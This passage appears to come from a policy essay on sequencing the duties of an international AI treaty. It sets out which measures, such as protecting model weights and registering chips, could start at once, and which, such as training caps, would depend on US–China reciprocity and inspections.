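A treaty's drafters can let some duties begin at once and attach conditions to those that would make a member lose its competitive position. For example, the United States could accept a cap that takes effect on the day China accepts the same cap and admits inspectors, while both countries' allies begin registering chips immediately.

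Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. Governments never agreed that the others had done so, and the target stayed at 20 percent. A condition in an AI treaty would need to be something officials could observe, such as a deposited ratification and a first completed inspection, because two rivals will seldom agree on whether an effort is "comparable".

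Duties that begin at once should pass two tests. A state should gain from carrying out the duty even if no other state does, and the duty should not slow its developers relative to a rival's. A cap on training fails both tests for a frontier power. Other measures pass more easily:

| Duty | When it could start | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting model weights from theft | At once | Protects the state's own developers |
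| Legal protection for whistleblowers | At once | Gives the government early warning at home |
| Registering large groups of chips | At once | Helps the state enforce its own laws |
| Testing models and reporting incidents | At once | Useful at home, though tests take some time |
| Waits before a new model helps build the next | When both powers accept them | Uses up the leader's advantage |
| A cap on training, or a halt | When both powers accept it and inspectors have begun work | Fails if one capable state carries on |

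Testing is the least certain of the duties meant to start early. If it delayed each American model by a month, American companies would ask why Chinese companies did not have to wait. Governments could reduce the delay by testing models during training instead of afterwards, and by paying for enough testers.

The treaty's inspectorate should also start at once, as the CTBTO did. Its staff could write the procedures for checking a data centre, train on members' computers and agree on how to protect trade secrets. The parties would then be able to start verifying a conditional cap within days of it taking effect, rather than years. The American lead is about seven months, and if hiring began only after the last ratification, all of that time could pass before the first inspection.
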